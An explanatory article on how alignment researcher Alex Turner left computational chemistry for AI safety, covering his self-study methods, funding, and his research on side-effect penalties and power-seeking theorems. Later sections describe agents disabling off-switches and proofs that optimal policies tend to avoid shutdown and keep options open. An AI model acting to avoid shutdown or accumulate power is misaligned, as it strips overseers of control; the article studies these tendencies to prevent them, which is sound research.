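# How Alex Turner moved into AI alignment: self-study, a CHAI internship and a change of PhD topic

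## How did Turner get from computational chemistry to alignment research in 2018?

Alex Turner, who writes online as TurnTrout, researches AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, especially systems more capable than people. He began a PhD in computer science at Oregon State University in the autumn of 2016 and was working on computational chemistry, which uses computers to model molecules, in his second year. In the first half of 2018 he dropped that work, won a summer internship in Berkeley and found a new advisor. He finished the PhD in 2022 with a dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, on whether people can build capable AI agents that have only a limited effect on the world and do not seek power on their own.

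Few university groups worked on alignment in 2018. The best known was the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which takes interns and was led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell at UC Berkeley. Even in 2021, Adam Gleave, then a PhD student at CHAI, thought that no other university lab had a critical mass of researchers in technical AI safety. That term is broader than alignment, but people in this story use the two almost interchangeably. Gleave's remark appeared in *May 2021* (2021), a grant report from the Long-Term Future Fund, which he helped manage and which pays for work on risks to humanity's long-run future.

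Like much of the early interest in alignment, Turner's came from outside universities. He read the Sequences, a long series of essays on reasoning by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was among the first people to work on alignment. The essays are the founding texts of LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. Turner also went to a workshop run by the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which taught techniques for reasoning and making decisions. He credits the Sequences with nearly every change he made in those months.

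Changing advisors is a big step for a PhD student. In American computer science departments, students usually receive a stipend, often paid from their advisor's research grant in return for work on the advisor's projects. A student who leaves the lab gives up that pay, and no other professor has to take them on. Researchers also tend to stay with their topics. Gleave observed that many PhD students interested in safety end up in labs that work on something unrelated, and that teams later hire people for the kind of work they have already done.

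Nearly everything on record about the switch comes from Turner himself. He described it in *Swimming Upstream*, a LessWrong post he wrote before the summer of 2018, and more briefly in *Looking back on my alignment PhD*, a 2022 retrospective. The 2018 post is much more detailed. He wrote it to encourage others, and its opening line presents his story as a case of careful planning that led to success, although the internship had not yet begun and he could not know how things would turn out.

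### The application

By January 2018 Turner had finished the Sequences and was curious about AI safety, but only as something to pursue later. He assumed he would have to study for years before he was worthy of the problem, though he writes that he would never have defended that assumption out loud. Then he came across several openings, including a summer internship at CHAI, which wanted applicants with strong mathematics and a research proposal. He was unsure of his mathematics, had accepted only weeks earlier that the problem was real, and had not read any of the field's results. He decided to apply anyway, because even if he failed he would learn where to put his effort.

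To find a topic, Turner opened *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that sets out five practical problems, such as how to keep a robot from breaking things on the way to its goal. It was 29 pages long, and he nearly talked himself out of the idea. He kept going because of an essay from the Sequences about how rarely people make a serious effort, even when everything may be at stake, and decided to try for five minutes. He picked the problem that interested him most and worked on stating what a solution would have to look like. Once he could state that, he writes, the idea followed trivially. All of this took about twenty minutes.

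Turner doubted the result because he thought that someone had probably had the idea already, or that it had an obvious flaw a newcomer would miss. Before he could grow attached to it, he assumed it would fail even in short-term applications and tried to find what was wrong with it. He also wrote code and ran experiments because he suspected his own judgement was biased, and the experiments supported the idea.

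He gives no details of those experiments, and an inventor's own tests are weak evidence that an idea is right. But an internship proposal only has to show people in the field that the applicant can find a real problem and think about it without supervision, so twenty minutes of thought followed by a determined attempt at refutation was a sensible use of the time. His expectations about originality later changed completely. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast about AI risk research, Turner said he assumes that such a small community has not thought of everything, and that he does not comb the literature before attacking a problem. He may well have started to learn this from the CHAI application, though he does not draw the connection himself.

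### The question about molecules

While the application was pending, Turner shared a taxi with Anna Salamon, one of CFAR's founders, and told her how he was preparing for technical work in AI safety. She asked, "Why are you working on molecules, then?"

He had been avoiding that question. He conceded to her that he might be staying put out of habit, and said he was unsure whether he could do anything about it. Then he put the matter off for another week. When he did take it up he used two techniques that CFAR taught. Goal factoring means listing what an activity is supposed to achieve and asking whether something else would achieve it better. Internal double crux means arguing out a conflict between two of one's own impulses until it becomes clear which belief each of them rests on. He told himself that looking could do no harm, because the value of information is never negative. (By the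 time he published the post he had stopped believing this of real people, but he left the thought in because he felt that editing it out would be dishonest.)

Turner found that he did not want to do chemistry, and that if he did nothing he would be doing it for four more years. He respected the people in the lab and thought their work was important, but it was wrong for him.

Turner's advisor did not share his view that preparing safety measures for more advanced AI was important, and Turner suspected that a request to change topic within the lab would fail. Leaving the lab meant giving up a paid research position with no promise of income after the summer. If no professor at Oregon State wanted a student in this area, he might have to end his studies, take on serious debt, or both. He estimated that tens of thousands of dollars were at risk. He also worried that he was being impulsive.

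Soon afterwards CHAI accepted him. He was elated, and then uneasy, because he thought an offer like that could easily make a person reckless.

### How he decided

Turner then asked for help and for suggestions of who else to ask. He talked to friends on CFAR's staff, his university's confidential services and people he knew in the LessWrong community. He also posted to a mailing list of CFAR alumni and heard back from safety researchers in several countries, some at universities and some at organisations such as the Future of Life Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, two nonprofits concerned with AI risk.

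He also looked for intelligent people who disagreed with him and tried to work out whether they knew something he did not, a habit he had built up since starting the Sequences. When he noticed that the computer scientist Dan Weld had taken a position he disagreed with at a 2017 AI conference at Asilomar, he went straight to Weld's interview. He also reread the chapter summaries of *Decisive*, a popular book on making choices, which he had read earlier in the year with this sort of situation in mind.

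Then he ran a pre-mortem, an exercise in which a planner imagines that the plan has failed and asks why. Turner imagined that a year had passed and that switching to AI safety had been a terrible mistake. He thought of a few reasons, which he does not list, and dealt with them. He also considered how much of his identity depended on the degree, and tried to prepare himself to lose the argument so that he wouldn't keep defending the switch just because he liked winning debates.

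The last obstacle was his advisor's disagreement. Turner had a detailed model of why AI safety was important, and he thought that in principle he should simply listen to the expert's objections, check whether his reasoning still held, and act on the answer. In practice, he found it harder to disagree with an expert face to face than privately, and harder still when being wrong would set back his career. He also knew that similar cases suggested he was wrong. Most graduate students who have this kind of dispute with an advisor, he wrote, are mistaken and come to regret it.

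He went ahead anyway, and justified it with the principle from the Sequences that argument screens off authority. If a geologist explains why a hillside is unstable and the listener can check every step, the geologist's authority adds little further evidence. Turner took this to mean that, given enough evidence, he had the right to disagree with honest, hardworking experts, even all of them together.

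### How well the reasoning holds up

The principle is reasonable when the listener can judge the argument about as well as the expert can, but Turner was only a few months into the subject. Experienced researchers often have a sense of which projects lead nowhere that they cannot fully put into words, and a newcomer who weighs only the stated arguments will ignore it. How much weight the advisor's hunch deserved depends on what the two of them disagreed about. It deserved a lot if the question was whether a given research method would work, but it is less clear that running a university lab gives a person reliable hunches about whether anyone should be preparing for AI systems far beyond those of 2018.

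Turner also had some authority on his side. In a footnote, he points out that 1,273 AI researchers had endorsed the Future of Life Institute's principles for AI. He also quotes a summary of a 2014 survey in which researchers on average gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040 and 90% by 2075. He admits he cited these for morale, since ideas should stand on their merits. They would not have settled the dispute, because a person can expect human-level AI by 2040 and still think that a second-year student with shaky mathematics should finish the degree he is being paid for.

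His choice of advisers is weaker. Apart from the university's own services, nearly everyone he mentions consulting belonged to the LessWrong and CFAR world or already worked on AI safety. They could tell him a lot about how to make the switch but were less useful on whether to make it, because most of them had presumably accepted the premise that AI risk is real and some had staked their careers on it. Reading opponents such as Weld helps test that premise, but it doesn't replace advice from a sympathetic professor with no stake in alignment, who might have told him to graduate first.

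Turner gives no figures for the outside view, and it is hard to see where he would have got them. He also conflates whether a student is right about the science with whether the student will be glad to have left, though the answer to one doesn't settle the other. His advisor had expertise relevant to the science, but only Turner could say whether he wanted to spend four more years studying molecules. His view on that has not changed. In his retrospective, *Looking back on my alignment PhD*, he lists not staying in computational chemistry first among the things he is proud of, and he thinks staying would have been awful for him.

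Turner could have answered the outside view better by pointing out that the leading academic group in the field had offered him a place for the summer. Most students who quarrel with an advisor over a new field have no such offer. People who knew the subject had looked at his proposal and wanted him, which was independent evidence about his prospects. He only had to apply to get this evidence, and he had it before he gave anything up. The acceptance was probably the strongest reason to think that his case was not typical, but Turner treats it mainly as a temptation to guard against.

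The two accounts also differ in tone. In 2018 Turner called the decision calculated, if frightening. In 2022 he remembered thinking that he would rather get expelled than miss the internship, and finding a new advisor "funding be damned". His willingness to be expelled suggests that he wasn't relying on the pre-mortem to decide. Most likely, he had more or less made up his mind once he had faced Salamon's question and CHAI had accepted him, and the weeks of consultation helped him work out how to leave safely more than whether to leave. That help still mattered, because much of the risk lay in whom he approached, in what order, and how he parted from a professor he still admired. He says that he is not a natural nonconformist and that conflict makes him nervous, so having a procedure may also have made the conversation bearable.

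### The new advisor and the money

Turner spent the summer of 2018 with CHAI, working under Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then a PhD student at Berkeley, and Turner's new advisor, Prasad Tadepalli, a professor of computer science at Oregon State. So he changed labs but stayed in the PhD programme at the same university. Filan names Tadepalli as the advisor when he introduces Turner on AXRP, but the two do not discuss the switch. In his dissertation's acknowledgements, Turner thanks Tadepalli for the freedom to choose his own research.

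The plan for the summer was to extend two ideas. One was Hadfield-Menell's inverse reward design, in which an AI system treats the objective its designer wrote down as evidence of what the designer wanted, rather than taking it literally. The other was Turner's own proposal, whitelist learning, in which an agent learns which kinds of change to its surroundings are acceptable and avoids the rest. He had warned in a footnote that the objectives might change, and before the summer was over he had designed a different method, attainable utility preservation. He, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli wrote a paper on it in 2019.

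Turner had been right to worry about money, but he still had an income. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019 grant recommendations* (2019) includes part of his grant application from early 2019, when he was a third-year student on a teaching assistantship. The teaching took time that he wanted for alignment, so he asked for enough money to cover one or more terms. The fund's managers recommended $30,000, in a round of 23 grants that totaled $923,150.

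Oliver Habryka, the manager who wrote up the grant decision, liked that Turner had read and reviewed mathematics textbooks in public, asked for feedback early, and started on open problems long before he had covered the recommended background. He wanted many others to copy that approach. But he thought research on impact measures, which are penalties meant to discourage an AI agent from causing large side effects, was very unlikely to make much progress on the core of alignment. He wrote that he would probably not have recommended the grant, or not one of that size, if other researchers whose judgement he trusted had not been excited by the work. Habryka belonged to the same small community as Turner and helped to run LessWrong, where Turner had published his reviews, but his open scepticism about the research makes his praise for the method easier to believe.

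Turner received a second $30,000 grant in January 2020 to cover living expenses and tuition while he studied when and why AI designs seek power. Habryka wrote in the Long-Term Future Fund's *September 2020* (2020) report that he had been happy with the quality of Turner's work since the first grant. He remained sceptical of impact measures but had become substantially more open to the idea that studying them could produce insights, and he singled out Turner's effort to explain his ideas clearly. The fund listed a third grant of $30,000 in 2021, for formalising the problem of avoiding side effects. In his dissertation, Turner also thanks Oregon State, the Centre for Effective Altruism and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative for funding.

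Turner left the chemistry lab about a year before the first grant, with no assurance that any such money would come, and his teaching post supported him in between. The $90,000 from the fund therefore paid for research time but did not make the switch possible. After the PhD, the same team of grantmakers also paid him a stipend, which was relatively high for them, according to the AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *alexander turner* page. They justified the amount partly by the quality of his earlier research and partly by what he could have earned in the private sector.

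## What did he study, and what did he learn about studying?

Turner started on mathematics textbooks in early 2018, around the time he applied to CHAI. He worked from the research guide of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a reading list for people who want to do alignment research. He reviewed the books on LessWrong under the name TurnTrout, in a series called *Becoming Stronger*, which also includes *Swimming Upstream* and a few other essays. These are the main book reviews in the series.

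| Posted | Book | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| February 2018 | *Naïve Set Theory* | Before CHAI's answer |
| March 2018 | *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* | Before CHAI's answer |
| April 2018 | *Linear Algebra Done Right* | Around the acceptance |
| May 2018 | *All of Statistics* | Probably after the acceptance |
| About 1 June 2018 | *Analysis I* | After the acceptance |
| July 2018 | *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* | CHAI summer |
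| August 2018 | *Analysis II* | CHAI summer |
| January 2019 | *Computability and Logic* | Back at Oregon State |
| December 2019 | *Judgment in Managerial Decision Making* | PhD |
| February 2020 | *Topology* | PhD |
| March 2020 | *A First Course in Ordinary Differential Equations* | PhD |
| April 2020 | *A Friendly Approach to Functional Analysis* | PhD |
| May 2020 | Euclid's *Elements* | PhD |
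| September 2021 | *Modern Principles of Economics* | PhD |

Turner doesn't date the application or the acceptance, so the third column is partly inferred. He saw CHAI's advertisement in January, and he read the set theory book in just over a week before reviewing it on 28 February. So he had probably worked out his proposal before he finished any book on MIRI's list. The acceptance is harder to date. He spent a week with CFAR between the March and April reviews, and if the taxi ride with Anna Salamon happened on that trip, CHAI accepted him in April at the earliest.

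If this is right, the textbooks did little to help him get the internship, even though the advertisement asked for strong mathematics. They helped him more with what came after. He began the statistics book because he had enrolled in a Bayesian statistics course without the prerequisites. To prepare for the summer, he read the book on reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding it for what it does. He also asked a deep learning professor whether he needed real analysis, the rigorous theory behind calculus, to make progress on fundamental problems in machine learning, and the professor said yes.

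In *Turning Up the Heat* (2018), his review of *Analysis II*, Turner explained why he didn't rely on learning mathematics only as his research required it. He thought that "concept-shaped holes are impossible to notice". For example, a researcher who has never studied information theory won't know to look for it when it offers a helpful view of a problem. Turner acknowledged that he had made a lot of progress on impact measures by learning mathematics as he needed it. His argument is a reason to survey many fields, but a weaker reason to do every exercise in a book, as he was doing.

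### How he worked through a book

Turner had a computer science degree, and early on he spent an hour confused by the word "function" in the set theory book because he read it as a programmer would. In programming, a function is a procedure that takes an input and computes something, but in set theory it is just a fixed set of pairs, so the doubling function contains (1, 2), (2, 4), (3, 6) and so on. He described the mistake in his review, *Set Up for Success* (2018), and a commenter suggested that he think of functions as "Platonic lookup tables". He also spent three hours staring at the proof of Zorn's lemma, gave up, went to his classes, and worked it out on the bus home.

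*Linear Algebra Done Right* has 561 exercises, and Turner did nearly all of them until the last three chapters, where he switched to a random 15% because he was learning little from the rest. If he had made no progress on a problem after 10 to 20 minutes, he took a small hint, then asked himself what should have made him look in that direction. He needed fewer hints as he went on, even though the problems got harder. In *Analysis I* he did every exercise without looking up any solutions. He often left his phone at home and read in an empty classroom, which he suspected had more than doubled what he learned per hour.

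The exercises sometimes gave him a reason for something he had only memorised. As an undergraduate he had learned that exponential functions eventually outgrow every polynomial. *Analysis II* showed him why:

$$e^x = 1 + x + \frac{x^2}{2!} + \frac{x^3}{3!} + \cdots$$

The sum contains every power of x, while a polynomial has a highest power n. For large enough positive x, the sum's term with power n + 1 alone exceeds the polynomial.

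Publishing the reviews let other people find his errors. In 2018 he gave the wrong formula for the derivative of an inverse function, and a reader wrote to correct it in November 2024.

### What he forgot

At first Turner finished about one textbook a month. Then he hurt his wrists typing up his ideas on impact measures. The injury took two years to heal fully, and he became somewhat depressed and read less. For a long time he assumed this was why he had lost his love of textbooks.

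By January 2021, when he published *Lessons I've Learned from Self-Teaching*, he had changed his mind. He could still read mathematics quickly and write proofs, but he had forgotten most of the definitions and theorems from the books, apart from those in fields like real analysis that he used in his research. Four months after reading a third of a graph theory textbook, he could barely remember the material that had been new to him. He estimated that he was failing to retain about 95% of the content long-term. His gains in general skill had also levelled off around the time of the injury, and he suspected that some part of him had noticed he was wasting his time.

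An interview in early 2020 had already exposed the problem. The interviewer asked him to integrate x log x, which takes one step of integration by parts:

$$\int x\log x\,dx = \frac{x^2}{2}\log x - \int \frac{x}{2}\,dx = \frac{x^2}{2}\log x - \frac{x^2}{4} + C$$

Turner was stumped and failed the interview. He had known about this gap for two years. In the spring of 2018 he admitted that he had forgotten how to integrate by parts and planned to go quickly through a calculus book. He brushed up on calculus in the spring of 2019, but had forgotten it again by the interview.

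One reader of the 2021 post disputed the example. He had also forgotten the formula, so he guessed x² log x, differentiated it to get 2x log x + x, and saw that he had to halve the guess and subtract x²/4. He thought this suggested that Turner lacked a deep enough intuition for what integration by parts does, and that memorising more would not have been the best solution.

The 95% figure is a guess, and Turner never tested himself on the old books. His new explanation for losing interest is also weaker than he makes it sound. As support, he says he enjoyed textbooks again once he began to retain them in late 2020, but his wrists had also healed by then. He had also reviewed four mathematics books between February and May 2020, before he changed his method. It is much easier to believe that he forgot what he had read, because the interview and the graph theory book are both evidence of it.

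### Spaced repetition

Turner drew five lessons. The first, which he considers the most important, is to put key concepts into a spaced repetition program, which shows each flashcard again at growing intervals, and to review them every day. He uses Anki. In college it had helped him learn to read 2,136 Japanese characters in 90 days, and he had got an A in an upper-level French class with no studying beyond reviewing cards. He had ruled it out for technical subjects because he had once tried and failed to memorise dozens of lines of pseudocode for a sorting algorithm.

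For a long time, Anki's standard setting multiplied the wait before a card's next review by 2.5 after each correct answer. If the first wait is one day and every answer is correct, the waits are about 1, 3, 6, 16, 39, 98 and 244 days, which makes seven reviews in about thirteen months. A wrong answer makes the wait short again.

Turner says that a user can therefore add the same number of cards every day at a constant average workload. This is nearly true, since the workload keeps rising but slowly enough that the habit stays manageable. With ten new cards a day and no mistakes, the user would face about 60 reviews a day after one year and about 90 after ten.

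Much depends on the quality of the cards. Turner makes cards only for concepts he already understands, and he adds example problems he can do in his head. He remakes any card he gets wrong more than four times in the first week. In 2021 he showed readers some long cards, including one that covered the whole definition of an integral. He later decided these were a mistake and switched almost entirely to cloze deletions, which are short sentences with a piece missing.

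Take eigenvectors, from linear algebra. Turner had trouble remembering what an eigenvalue was in a deep learning class, and this was one of his reasons for going back to the subject. A learner who has understood the idea could split it into three cards:

- **Complete the definition:** a nonzero vector v is an eigenvector of a linear map T if T(v) = [...]. *Answer:* λv for some number λ, called the eigenvalue.
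- **Work an example:** a map sends (x, y) to (2x, 3y). Name two eigenvectors that point in different directions, with their eigenvalues. *Answer:* (1, 0) with eigenvalue 2 and (0, 1) with eigenvalue 3.
- **Explain a failure:** why does a quarter turn of the plane have no real eigenvectors? *Answer:* it moves every nonzero vector off its own line, so no vector is merely stretched.

The second and third cards are there because a person can recite the first without understanding it. Turner also grades himself on understanding. If a card asks for the gravitational force between an apple and a person, he passes it if he sets up the calculation correctly, even if he doesn't finish the arithmetic.

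About a year later, he reported in the comments that he had reviewed Anki cards on 362 of the past 365 days, for an average of 19 minutes a day. That is around 115 hours, though he suspected the reviews had taken longer. He thought it was very much worth the time, but he published no figures on how much he remembered. He also said he would probably never use some of this mathematics in his research, and that this didn't matter because it took so little effort to retain with Anki.

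Some other readers had less luck. One who reviewed the post for LessWrong endorsed the other four lessons but rejected this one, having tried and failed several times to build the habit. Another kept up 100 to 200 cards for months and found that he often forgot the material, while he needed no cards to remember things he had understood deeply. One reader, though, had used Anki to learn all the mathematics he needed to get into university. People who comment on a post about Anki aren't a random sample, but the failures suggest that "every day without fail" is the hard part. Turner had made well over ten thousand cards before he tried this with mathematics.

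Controlled experiments give better evidence that spacing works. In 2018, Turner justified his linear algebra exercises by quoting the abstract of *Increasing Retention Without Increasing Study Time* (2007), by the psychologists Doug Rohrer and Harold Pashler. The passage he quoted recommends studying until mastery and then stopping, and it ends just before a sentence on the benefit of spreading study over separate sessions.

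Rohrer and Kelli Taylor had tested this on mathematics in 2006. They taught college students to count the possible orderings of a set of letters. Some students did ten practice problems in one sitting, and others did five and then another five a week later. The two groups scored about the same on a test after one week. After four weeks, the students who had spread out their practice got 64% right, against 32% for the others.

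In a larger trial published in 2020, Rohrer and three colleagues had 54 seventh-grade classes do either blocked assignments, with problems of one kind grouped together, or mixed ones that spread each kind over several months. On a surprise test a month after the last assignment, the mixed group scored 61% and the blocked group 38%, a difference of 0.83 standard deviations, which is large for a classroom study. Not all of the difference comes from spacing, because mixed problems also make students work out which method to use.

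The students in both experiments solved problems, so the results support Turner's worked-example cards more directly than his definition cards. Neither experiment involved an adult reviewing graduate-level mathematics for years.

### The other four lessons

Turner's second lesson is to read several textbooks at once. Mathematics builds on itself, and someone who reads straight through one book reaches each new idea before absorbing the last. When he wrote the post, he was reading a quantum computing textbook, a broad survey of higher mathematics and a very easy physics book. A commenter on his first review had recommended learning many fields together because it makes the connections between them easier to see, and Turner says he ignored similar early advice from the mathematician Qiaochu Yuan. Alternating between books also spaces out the study of each one.

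The third is to stop finishing books. He argues that important concepts come up everywhere, so nobody who studies physics will discover twenty years later that they forgot to learn about force. He recommends learning the most useful 20 to 40% of a book and moving on. He admits that he had finished books partly because it looked good to say he had, and in *Looking back on my alignment PhD* he added that he had been trying to catch up with thinkers he admired.

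Beginners should treat this lesson with the most caution. One reader pointed out that people tend to skip the hardest exercises, and the easy ones may not be the important 20%. Turner himself built his lasting skill, writing proofs, by doing hundreds of exercises in books he worked through to the end. He also says that a sense of what to skip comes with having read more. Someone new to proofs might do better to finish one or two books properly before starting to skip.

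Fourth, he advises choosing easier books. A student who takes up fluid mechanics without knowing partial differential equations has to learn the equations, the physical laws and their connection to real water all at once, and Turner thinks this takes longer than learning them one after another. He would start with a simple book without calculus. The student can use Archimedes' principle, that a fluid pushes up on an object with a force equal to the weight of the fluid it displaces, to understand why logs float and rocks sink. The equations come later, when they are the only confusing part left. Turner had known this advice for years without applying it, perhaps, he says, because he never recognised when to use it.

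The last lesson is to accept approximate models. In 2019, a year after leaving the computational chemistry lab, Turner tried to learn some chemistry from a high school textbook and got stuck in chapter two. The book drew electrons as particles circling a nucleus and acknowledged that the picture was wrong. He wanted to know why electrons can have only certain energies, which takes quantum mechanics to explain, and the rest felt fake without that explanation. He gradually stopped opening the book. He now advises noting the confusion, carrying on, and correcting it when the flashcard comes up again.

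## What research came out of the switch, and what does he think of it now?

Most of the mathematics Turner retained was what he used in his research. During his PhD, he studied how to keep an AI agent from causing harmful side effects. In autumn 2019, he also began studying why agents with very different goals would all have reason to seek power. He stopped working on both topics in mid-2022.

### From whitelisting to attainable utility

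Turner's work on side effects began with whitelist learning, the proposal that won him the CHAI internship. If a cleaning robot's list of acceptable changes includes a vase moving across the room but not a vase breaking into shards, the robot has a reason to steer around the vase, even though nobody wrote a rule about breaking things.

The list is the weak point because the agent needs a way to sort the world into kinds of object, and it treats harmless changes as damage if nobody thought to list them. Turner came to see the idea as a flawed first attempt and replaced it after changing his mind about what impact is. Earlier methods measured how much the world had changed, but he decided that an event matters because it changes what someone can achieve. By that standard, a bomb that goes off in an empty desert has no real impact, even though it moves a lot of sand, because it ruins nobody's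 plans.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, turned this into a penalty. They gave the agent a task and a set of auxiliary goals, which could be random. Before each action, the agent compares how well it could pursue each auxiliary goal after acting with how well it could pursue it after doing nothing. Its reward under attainable utility preservation (AUP) is

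$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

R(s, a) is the task reward for taking action a in state s, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. Q_i(s, a) is the total reward the agent could collect under auxiliary goal i if it took action a and then pursued that goal as well as possible, with later rewards counting slightly less. The top sum is the total change in the agent's abilities. Dividing by the bottom sum stops the penalty from depending on the scale of the rewards, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

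In one of the paper's test environments, a crate stands between the agent and its destination. The agent can shove the crate into a corner, where it is stuck for good, or take a slightly longer way around. Suppose there are three auxiliary goals, with these invented values:

| Auxiliary goal | Do nothing | Shove the crate | Take one step of the detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crate in the middle of the room | 10 | 2 | 10 |
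| Crate in the corner | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Agent back at the start | 6 | 5 | 5 |

The shove changes the values by 8, 1 and 1, a total of 10. Dividing by 24 (the total for doing nothing) and multiplying by the paper's default λ of 0.67 gives a penalty of about 0.28. One step of the detour changes the total by only 1, so its penalty is about 0.03. Reaching the destination gives a reward of 1, but it also ends the episode, so the agent loses its ability to do anything else and receives the full penalty of 0.67. That leaves 0.33. If the detour replaces the shove with three ordinary steps, the agent ends up with about 0.24 by going around the crate and about 0.05 by shoving it. Without the penalty, it would take the short route because it would get its reward sooner.

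The same arithmetic shows why λ has to stay below 1 here. Above 1, the agent loses more by ending the episode than it gains from the task, and in the experiments it never finished.

The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses to discourage the agent from preventing its own shutdown. If the designers are about to switch the agent off, doing nothing leaves it unable to achieve any goal, so disabling the switch counts as a huge gain. If only losses were penalised, the agent could disable the switch without penalty.

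Turner and colleagues tested this on five small grids. One had the crate, and the others had a person to avoid bumping into, an off-switch to leave alone, a moving pallet to leave alone, and a vase that the agent had to rescue from a conveyor belt without putting it back. An agent that planned ahead with the full AUP penalty passed all five tests, while an ordinary agent failed three. A simpler AUP agent, which looked only one step ahead, disabled the off-switch because most of the consequences came later. Relative reachability, a rival method by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues that penalises an agent for making states harder to reach, failed two tests. Turner and colleagues attribute this to design choices and predict that relative reachability would also pass if it used the same ones as AUP.

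Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment causes another problem, which Daniel Filan raised with Turner on AXRP. Suppose a robot opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will blow in and smash a vase unless the robot closes the door. Once the door is open, "doing nothing" means a broken vase, so closing the door changes the robot's abilities and earns a penalty. Turner had no clean solution. He wanted a penalty that would lead the robot to counteract the wind but leave people free to respond to what it had done, and the formula doesn't distinguish between these cases.

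### Why random goals worked

The experiments used 30 random auxiliary goals by default, but five were enough. In later work, which became a chapter of *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, AUP also worked in much larger grids based on Conway's Game of Life, where patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. A single auxiliary goal was enough in those grids, and the AUP agent sometimes did better at its task than an agent with no penalty.

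This was puzzling, because if the ability to achieve one goal were unrelated to the ability to achieve another, the designers would need an enormous number of random goals before one happened to resemble "don't break things". There were obvious informal answers, such as that a dead agent can't achieve anything, but Turner told Filan that in 2019 he had no idea how to explain it formally. He started working out what AUP would do in tiny environments, and realised that he was also studying instrumental convergence, the claim that many different final goals favour the same intermediate steps, such as gaining resources or staying switched on. Philosophers and AI researchers had argued for this in prose, but sceptics such as the computer scientist Yann LeCun thought its proponents were reading human drives into machines.

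Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave the claim a mathematical form. They define an agent's power in a state as its average ability to achieve a range of goals from there:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\!\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

V* is the most reward the agent could collect from state s under reward function R, when each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ. The formula subtracts the reward for s because the agent is already there and can't change that reward. It then averages the result over many reward functions, and the factor in front converts the total into a reward per step.

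An agent at a fork can go left to outcome A, where it stays forever, or right to a room from which it can pick B, C or D and stay there forever. The reward for each state is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. After going left, the agent has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. In the room on the right, it has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

Now suppose the agent cares only about where it ends up. All four outcomes are equally likely to have the highest reward, so A is best for a quarter of reward functions and going right is optimal for the other three quarters. The agent needs no drive for power to go right, because most of the possible best outcomes are there.

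The general argument doesn't need the uniform draws, which just make the sum easy. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Six put the highest reward on A, and 18 put it somewhere on the right. Turner and colleagues prove a weaker but much more general version. If one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the larger set as the smaller one. Shutdown is usually one outcome among many, so most rearrangements make it optimal to avoid being switched off.

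This also helps explain AUP. An agent that breaks something or gets stuck loses options required for many goals, so a random goal can partly stand in for the goal its designers intended.

The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see all of the current one.
- The agent acts optimally for its reward function. Real trained systems rarely do.
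- Rewards depend on states. On AXRP, Turner described a later result in which goals can depend on the whole history of actions and observations, and in deterministic environments the tendency then disappears.
- The larger set of outcomes contains an exact copy of the smaller one, and the agent maximises its average reward over the long run. There is a version for agents that discount the future, but it needs a stricter symmetry.
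- "Most" gives every rearrangement equal weight, although designers don't choose reward functions at random.

The results can therefore depend on small details of the environment. In Pac-Man, a far-sighted agent tends to avoid the ghosts if each way of losing leaves a different final screen, but Turner conceded to Filan that this result no longer holds if every game ends on the same screen. Seeking power can also be a waste of time. Someone whose teleporter can reach anywhere on Earth except one spot has no reason to spend a day upgrading it unless they want to go to that spot. The paper proves results about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, but only conjectures that agents would accumulate resources at others' expense.

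*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) dropped the assumption of optimality and required only that the decision process be retargetable. Roughly, this means that whenever one setting makes the process choose the smaller set of outcomes, swapping some of the inputs makes it choose the larger one. An agent that always picks the same action, whatever its settings, doesn't qualify. If each setting that leads to the smaller set has n distinct counterparts that lead to the larger one, the larger set is chosen at least n times as often. At the fork above, n is 3.

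### How he worked

Near the end of the AXRP interview, Turner said he looks for the smallest example that still confuses him. When he studied instrumental convergence, he drew environments with a handful of states and asked what an optimal agent would do in each. For a while he suspected there was no general explanation, only separate facts, but this felt wrong to him and he kept drawing.

He also keeps a list of open problems and goes back to it whenever he understands something new. For about a year, he tried every three months or so to generalise his power-seeking results. He failed about three times before finding the right formulation, and worked on AUP for his thesis in between. When he reads an argument for AI risk, he asks how he could "drive a car through" it, meaning he looks for conditions in the argument that a designer could break.

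His habit of thinking before searching the literature probably did him little harm. His first idea was to use a whitelist to avoid side effects, and a paper by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, also from 2018, used a similar approach. He caught up on the literature before publishing. The AUP paper discusses their method, and the power paper compares his definition with an older measure called empowerment and argues that his gives more sensible answers. The habit suits a small field with few formal results, but in a mature field a student who worked this way might spend a year rediscovering a textbook theorem.

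### His verdict

The research went well by academic standards. Two of Turner's papers were spotlights at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, which gives that distinction to a small share of accepted papers. But in *Looking back on my alignment PhD*, he called AUP "pointless for AGI alignment", where AGI means AI with general abilities at or above the human level. Though he was still proud that AUP worked, he thought he should have stopped working on both impact measures and power-seeking much earlier.

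In the summer of 2019, Filan had advised Turner to put together a picture of the whole alignment problem. Turner felt unready and told himself he should read more papers first, which he later called a rationalisation. Proving theorems was comfortable because the problems had clear boundaries, and he kept doing it without asking whether the theorems mattered.

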